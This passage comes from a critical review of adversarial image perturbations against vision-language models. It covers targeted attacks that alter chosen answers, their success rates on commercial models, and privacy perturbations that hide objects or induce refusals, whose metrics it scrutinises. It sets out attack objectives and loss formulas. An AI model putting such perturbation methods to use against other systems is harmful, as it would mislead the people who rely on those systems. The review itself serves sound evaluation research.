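The scoring is less convincing. Other VLMs answer each question for the original and the edited picture, and an attack scores 1 if the answer to the perturbed image is at least as close to the edited picture's answer as to the original's. Suppose an answer should stay the same, and the reference answers are "on a wooden table" for the original and "on the table" for the edited picture. If the attacked VLM still replies "on a wooden table", the answer has been preserved but the attack scores 0. If the two reference answers are identical, any reply scores 1. The method therefore can't measure preservation on the 502 questions for which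 it matters most.

With one similarity model and a majority vote over the reference VLMs, the score at a budget of 16/255 was 0.47 for the simpler attack and 0.51 when the target was the edited picture instead of the words. A better optimisation method raised it to 0.63. The results combine both groups of questions, so these gains may be poor evidence of how well the attacks preserve answers that should not change. Reporting the groups separately, and scoring those answers by agreement with the ones given for the clean image, would make the test much more useful.

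Consistency across tasks also matters. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes an attack that changes an object's identity consistently in captions, object locations, region labels and detections. If a test required detections to stay the same because the attacker was targeting captions, it would count this consistency as damage. For this attack, the descriptions of the other objects should stay the same in every task.

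### Newer commercial models

The five open models in Cao and colleagues' main test date from 2023 and 2024, and Jang and colleagues attacked LLaVA models of the same generation. Cao and colleagues also tried 500 images on two commercial models, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, which are now old too. On GPT-4, IPGA-R changed 16.6% of the target answers as intended and left 93.2% of the unrelated ones correct, so its joint success rate was between 9.8% and 16.6%. On Gemini 2.5, the figures were 8.2% and 92.6%, so it made 41 intended changes and broke 37 unrelated answers, which is hardly selective. Most unrelated answers stayed correct mainly because the perturbations had little effect on these models.

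Attacks on newer commercial models are much stronger, but the published figures are for replacing the whole image. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The "detail" in the title refers to matching small crops of the source and target images, and the attack still aims to make one whole image pass for another. The success rate and keyword score measure how much of the target image the model recognizes.

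A VLM can name the new subject and still describe parts of the old scene, as with the tabby on the stone steps, so a 97% success rate does not necessarily mean that almost nothing of the original photograph survives. These rates also don't show that an attacker could change one detail of GPT-6 Astra's description as reliably as the whole description. Testing both points requires asking unrelated questions about the same perturbed images, with the clean images and ordinary compressed copies as controls.

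## Do images perturbed for privacy keep working for other uses?

Someone who posts a photograph of their living room may want the website to tag the sofa, caption the picture for blind visitors and show it in search results, but may not want a stranger's VLM to work out where they live. Privacy perturbations aim to prevent the unwanted use while allowing the others, and in published tests they partly succeed. The VLM that the perturbation was computed on still answers most ordinary questions about the photograph. Few of these tests check whether the answers are right, and none of them includes a tagging or search tool.

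### What has to survive

Researchers define success in different ways. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues want a VLM to miss whatever is in a chosen region and describe the rest as before. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, add that the VLM should not invent anything to replace the missing object.

Other methods leave every object visible and try to control which questions the VLM answers. *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to make it refuse questions about the owner's income, health or location but still answer questions about the furniture. *Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also aims for refusals to private questions, and requires the answers to other questions to stay almost the same. The method in *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues,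 2026) instead disrupts everything a VLM reports about the photograph and lets trusted users recover the original.

| Method | The private content is protected if | The photograph is still usable if |
|---|---|---|
| Brachemi Meftah and colleagues | the VLM no longer detects the object | the caption and embedding resemble those of the clean image |
| Guesmi and Shafique | the caption no longer names the object | the caption keeps the other objects and invents none |
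| Fan and colleagues | the VLM refuses private questions | the VLM does not refuse other questions |
| Bai and colleagues | the answer to a private question becomes "Unknown" | the answers to other questions barely change |
| Lu and colleagues | the caption no longer resembles the original caption | people see the same picture and can recover the original |

A caption that barely changes therefore counts in favour of the first method and against the last.

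### Why a very similar caption can be a bad sign

The method of Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, VIP, works inside the VLM's image encoder. It lowers both the attention that goes to the private patches and the size of their value vectors, the lists of numbers through which patches pass on their content:

loss = Σ (attention to private patches) + λ · Σ (size of their value vectors)

The sums cover the first layer of LLaVA's encoder and the first 24 layers in InstructBLIP and BLIP-2. Later layers mix the patches, so a patch's position no longer identifies its content. When the sums covered 32 layers, InstructBLIP still detected 79% of the objects.

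Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested VIP on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They treated the box around a labelled object as the private region and asked each VLM whether that object was in the image. All the objects were detectable before the attack. For comparison, they adapted an earlier attack, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), to target only the private patches. PRM pushes patch features away from their clean values. Caption similarity in the table compares the captions of the clean and perturbed images, with SBERT as the text encoder.

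| VLM | Method | Objects still detected | SSIM | Caption similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | PRM | 17.1% | 0.986 | 0.375 |
| LLaVA | VIP | 1.7% | 0.769 | 0.510 |
| InstructBLIP | PRM | 34.1% | 0.987 | 0.147 |
| InstructBLIP | VIP | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.302 |
| BLIP-2 | PRM | 19.6% | 0.987 | 0.114 |
| BLIP-2 | VIP | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.302 |

VIP hid more objects and kept the captions closer to the originals, but it changed the photographs much more, as its lower structural similarity (SSIM) shows. PRM had a perturbation budget in this comparison and VIP had none. Removing PRM's budget did not close the gap on LLaVA, where its SSIM fell to 0.670 and its caption similarity to 0.338. But VIP's advantage in hiding objects depends on being able to make large changes. With a budget of 20/255, it left 31% of objects detectable on BLIP-2 and 40% on InstructBLIP, more than PRM left with its budget.

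A caption similarity of 0.510 is hard to judge. The private regions covered 62% of the image on average in the LLaVA test, and ImageNet photographs usually show one main subject. If the clean caption is "a hen standing on grass", a VLM that misses the hen can only describe the grass. A caption that scored 1 would still mention the hen. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues acknowledge that a very high score would mean the hiding had failed, but they do not give the score that perfect hiding would produce. An evaluator could estimate that score by painting background over the object and comparing the VLM's captions for the edited and original images.

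The caption similarity score can be misleading, as shown by a variant of VIP called "V", which shrinks the value vectors and ignores attention. On LLaVA it reached a caption similarity of 0.732, the highest of the three variants, yet LLaVA still detected 58.3% of the objects and SSIM fell to 0.665. The researchers read some of the captions and found that LLaVA often swapped the hidden object for a related one, such as a sea anemone for a lionfish. It also called a hen a bird, which is vague but true, so part of the private content was still there. Both kinds of answer raise the similarity score.

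### Scoring only the successes

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues calculated caption similarity only for photographs in which the VLM missed the object. Otherwise, failed attempts at hiding the object would have raised the score. The averages for the two methods therefore cover different sets of photographs. On LLaVA, PRM's average covers 829 photographs and VIP's covers 983.

In this case, the difference doesn't explain VIP's lead. VIP alone succeeded on at most 171 photographs. Even if all of them had a perfect similarity of 1, VIP's average on the photographs that both methods hid would be at least 0.41, and PRM's could be at most 0.40. On InstructBLIP, where PRM succeeded on 659 photographs and VIP on 895, the same calculation doesn't rule out that VIP's lead comes from the choice of photographs.

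The average covers only successes, so it also doesn't show how many of the 1,000 photographs turned out well. The researchers list three kinds of failure: the VLM detects the object, SSIM falls below 0.7, or the new caption doesn't resemble the old one. They show examples but don't report how many photographs avoided all three, which an owner would want to know.

The detection rates should also be read with caution, because the optimisation stopped once the VLM no longer detected the object, apparently on the same yes-or-no question that the researchers used for scoring. A VLM that answers "no" when asked whether an image contains a hen might still answer "a hen" when asked what the animal is.

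### What the model puts in the gap

Guesmi and Shafique argue that VIP leaves a gap in the features that reach the language model, and that the model fills this gap with something plausible. In one of their examples, a person sits on a park bench among pigeons. After VIP was applied, InstructBLIP no longer mentioned the person but described an abstract painting and a fire hydrant.

The paper's own method makes the encoder's features for private patches resemble those of the background. Its loss has three main terms. The first matches the average and spread of the private features to those of the background features. The second pulls each private feature towards a weighted average of background features, and the third keeps the background features close to their clean values. In the park example, the caption of the perturbed image left out the person but kept the bench and the pigeons.

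They measure the two goals by listing the objects that each caption names:

preservation = objects in both captions / objects in the clean caption

invention = new objects that a detector cannot find / objects in the perturbed caption

The detector is GLIP, which searches an image for objects that match a phrase. Suppose the clean image's caption includes a hen, a fence, grass and a bucket, and the perturbed image's caption includes a fence, grass and a dog. Preservation is 2/4 because two of the four original objects remain. If GLIP finds no dog, invention is 1/3 because one of the three objects in the new caption is invented. Measuring preservation and invention is a better test than caption similarity because it separates lost objects from invented ones.

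The results below are for 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| VLM | Method | Objects hidden | Preservation | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | VIP | 98% | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| LLaVA | Background matching | 98% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| InstructBLIP | VIP | 93% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| InstructBLIP | Background matching | 92% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| BLIP-2 | VIP | 96% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| BLIP-2 | Background matching | 95% | 0.83 | 0.17 |

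The gap was wider on COCO photographs, which tend to show more objects. LLaVA's preservation score was 0.48 with VIP and 0.82 with background matching.

However, preservation and invention add up to exactly 1.00 in every row except the first, and in 23 of the 24 results that Guesmi and Shafique report for the four methods they tested, although their definitions don't require this. In the example with the hen, the two scores add up to 0.83. The scores would always add up to 1 if both captions named the same number of objects and GLIP rejected every new one, but that is unlikely to happen across three VLMs and two datasets. The researchers may have calculated one score from the other, in which case the invention scores are not separate evidence that the VLMs invented less.

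The preservation scores are also surprisingly high, given that the formula counts the hidden object among the objects to preserve. In the example, perfect hiding would score only 3/4. A score of 0.83 on BLIP-2 with 95% of the objects hidden would require clean captions that name between five and six objects each, even if the perturbation removed no other objects, but BLIP-2 usually writes one short sentence. The scores would make more sense if the researchers had left the hidden object out of the count.

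The comparison may also be unfair to VIP. Guesmi and Shafique gave every method a budget of 51/255. When Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tried that budget on BLIP-2, VIP's caption similarity was only 0.178, compared with 0.302 without a limit.

Background matching doesn't always stop a model from inventing objects either. In a photograph of a coral reef, InstructBLIP described a sea urchin in place of the hidden object. Guesmi and Shafique treat this as a milder fault because a sea urchin fits the scene. The owner's privacy may be safe, but the caption would still misinform a blind visitor who relied on it.

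### An answer is not always a right answer

Owners may worry more about what a VLM could infer from the whole scene than about any one object in it. Fan and colleagues built a test set for this problem, VPI-COCO, from 522 COCO photographs. It has 2,709 questions about private matters, such as the owner's income, occupation or marital status, and 4,149 ordinary questions from an existing collection.

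Their perturbation makes refusal words such as "Unknown" more likely after a private question and less likely after an ordinary one:

loss = −0.6 · log P( refusal | private question ) + 0.4 · log P( refusal | ordinary question )

Each term is an average over the questions used for optimisation, and the budget is 6/255. The table shows the share of questions that each VLM answered.

| VLM | Private questions, clean | Private questions, perturbed | Ordinary questions, clean | Ordinary questions, perturbed |
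|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 77.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 93.6% | 13.6% | 97.0% | 94.7% |
| Otter | 93.1% | 24.8% | 93.4% | 88.6% |

Adding the term for ordinary questions raised BLIP-2's answer rate on ordinary questions about the perturbed photographs from 74.8% to 90.5%, while its rate on private questions rose by less than two points. The older approach of masking or replacing sensitive regions did worse on both counts, with 80.5% of ordinary questions and 60.7% of private ones still answered.

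But the 90.5% counts every response that isn't a refusal, so if BLIP-2 calls a blue car red, the question still counts as answered. Likewise, the loss penalises "Unknown" but not a wrong colour. The images might therefore be considerably less useful than they appear from the table. Fan and colleagues could have checked this with the data they had, since the ordinary questions come with human answers. For the private questions, the measure understates the protection, because a wrong guess about someone's income counts as a leak.

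The paper's introduction reports average answer rates of 17.3% for private questions and 92.6% for ordinary ones, but the three VLMs in the table average 20.6% and 91.3%, and Fan and colleagues don't explain the difference. The table does support the abstract's claims that the rates are below 25% and above 88%.

InstructBLIP's 13.55% answer rate on private questions is probably too favourable as well, because it is identical to the rate on the private questions the researchers used to compute the perturbations. InstructBLIP answered 31.6% of the private questions they held out. Otter answered 12.3% of the private questions used and 36.0% of those held out. There was no such gap for ordinary questions. InstructBLIP answered more than 92% of them and Otter more than 86%, whether or not the researchers had used them in the optimisation.

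### Keeping the same answer

Bai and colleagues apply a stricter standard, counting an answer to an ordinary question as preserved only if its BERTScore with the answer to the clean image is above 0.9. BERTScore matches the words in two texts by their embeddings, so a paraphrase can score well. A wrong answer can also score well if the answer to the clean image was wrong in the same way.

One study used 200 photographs that contain private information, such as faces, passports and prescriptions. It had 190 ordinary questions and ten private questions for each of 24 categories. The perturbations had a budget of 16/255 and were computed using 20% of the private questions and 5% of the ordinary ones. On BLIP-2, they changed 93.0% of the private answers to "Unknown", while 92.4% of the ordinary answers survived. CroPA, an earlier attack, was optimised only on the private questions. It changed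 91.3% of the private answers to "Unknown", but only 55.3% of the ordinary answers survived.

The perturbation worked less well on LLaVA. It changed 98.3% of answers to private questions to "Unknown", but left only 77.6% of answers to ordinary questions unchanged. The paper's overall average of 92.0% for LLaVA makes this loss hard to see because it includes two measures of success on private questions and only one on ordinary questions.

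Bai and colleagues call a BERTScore of 0.9 an exceptionally strict threshold and note that even the best translation systems typically score below it. That comparison is fair for whole sentences, but most of their ordinary questions ask whether something is visible or how many there are, so one word can be a complete answer. "Yes" and "no" appear in similar contexts and may have similar embeddings, as may "two" and "three". The researchers don't report how BERTScore rates such pairs. Checking whether the answers match exactly would be safer for these questions.

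Rotating a protected photograph, blurring it, adding noise, changing its brightness or reducing its colour depth also lowered the share of BLIP-2's ordinary answers that matched the originals, from 92.4% to between 79% and 80%. The researchers did not apply the same edits to the clean photographs, so the perturbation's share of this loss is unknown.

### Which questions are private

These scores also depend on how the researchers sort the questions. Bai and colleagues classify "How many people's faces are visible in this image?" as private and "How many people are captured in the image?" as ordinary, but in most photographs the two questions have the same answer. A VLM that refused the first and answered the second would score perfectly on both measures and still reveal the number. Bai and colleagues also classify a question about the image's socioeconomic context as ordinary, though it is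 close to the income questions that Fan and colleagues treat as private.

In *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested blurring and masking, which are not adversarial perturbations, and used the same questions to measure both privacy and usefulness. They asked LLaVA eight questions about 736 photographs of landmarks, all concerning personal information such as the location of the photograph or the person's job. The answers for blurred photographs had an average similarity of 75% with the original answers, and those for masked photographs 74%. They count this similarity as preserved usefulness, but if LLaVA still names the city after the blurring, the answer is similar because the protection failed. To show whether the photographs were still usable, the test would need separate questions about the rest of the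 scene.

### Giving trusted users the original

With CloakDiff, Lu and colleagues avoid having to choose which content to preserve for the VLM. The method first uses an image generator to edit the photograph so that VLMs misread it. An invertible network then hides the original photograph inside the edited one, and a trusted user can recover the original by running the network backwards.

The evaluation covered nine VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL, and counted low similarity between the captions of the original and protected photographs as success. On COCO photographs, caption similarity, measured by CIDEr and rescaled to 0–100, ranged from 6 on Flamingo to 57 on BLIP. The protection of personal attributes was also uneven. LLaVA's score for inferring occupation fell from 0.31 to 0.07, but its score for education only from 0.43 to 0.38.

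For anyone without the inverse network, the protected photograph is usable mainly for viewing. A VLM would probably describe it badly to a blind visitor, and the loss has no term to preserve ordinary answers.

The recovered photographs were very close to the originals, with a PSNR of 44.4 decibels, or a typical error of about 1.5 steps per pixel value. Recovery was worse after JPEG compression, with a PSNR of 30.3 decibels, or an error of about 8 steps. Even PNG, which is lossless, reduced PSNR to 36.4 decibels, probably because the file stores pixel values as whole numbers.

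In practice, a "trusted user" is anyone who has the protected photograph and the inverse network, because recovery requires no separate key for each picture. If the network became public, anyone could restore the photographs. One scenario that Lu and colleagues consider is safer, because the website itself receives the original and applies the protection. The website could then run its tagging and search tools on the original before publishing the protected copy, but the owner would have to trust it with the private content.

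### Other models and other software

All of these methods use VLMs to judge what the perturbation has preserved. Fan and colleagues say they want to protect tagging and recommendation on social media, but they test neither. No one in this group tested whether the protected photographs still worked with a detector, a segmentation network or an image search tool.

Guesmi and Shafique came closest to testing whether images perturbed for privacy still work for other uses, because they ran GLIP on their perturbed photographs. But they used it only to check new objects in the VLM's captions. Prompting GLIP to detect the fence and the grass as well would have shown whether an independent detector could still use the background, and prompting it to detect the hen would have shown whether the hen was hidden from GLIP too. Their results also rely on GLIP working normally on these images. If the perturbation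 makes GLIP miss objects, a real object that the clean caption left out could be counted as one the VLM invented.

Some of the tests did use held-out VLMs. Bai and colleagues computed perturbations on BLIP-2 and tried them on three other models.

| VLM | Private answers changed | Ordinary answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 53.8% | 98.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.3% | 86.6% |
| LLaVA | 10.4% | 96.8% |

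The photographs stayed usable on LLaVA largely because the perturbation had very little effect on the model, which also still gave the private answers. Even on InstructBLIP, which is closely related to BLIP-2, only 9.6% of the private answers became "Unknown". Fan and colleagues also found that their protection transferred poorly to other VLMs. A website's tagging tool with an unrelated encoder would therefore probably still work on a lightly perturbed photograph, but it would probably also recognize the private content.

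Image search could be more sensitive if it uses the same encoder as the attacked VLM. Many search tools rank photographs by how close their embeddings are to the query's, so a shift in the embedding can change the ranking directly. After VIP, average similarity between the clean and perturbed image features was 0.480 on LLaVA and below 0.3 on the other two VLMs. Some of that shift is intended, because a photograph of a hen on grass should no longer rank highly for "hen". Brachemi Meftah and colleagues could easily have tested whether it still ranks as highly for "grass", using the perturbed photographs they already had.
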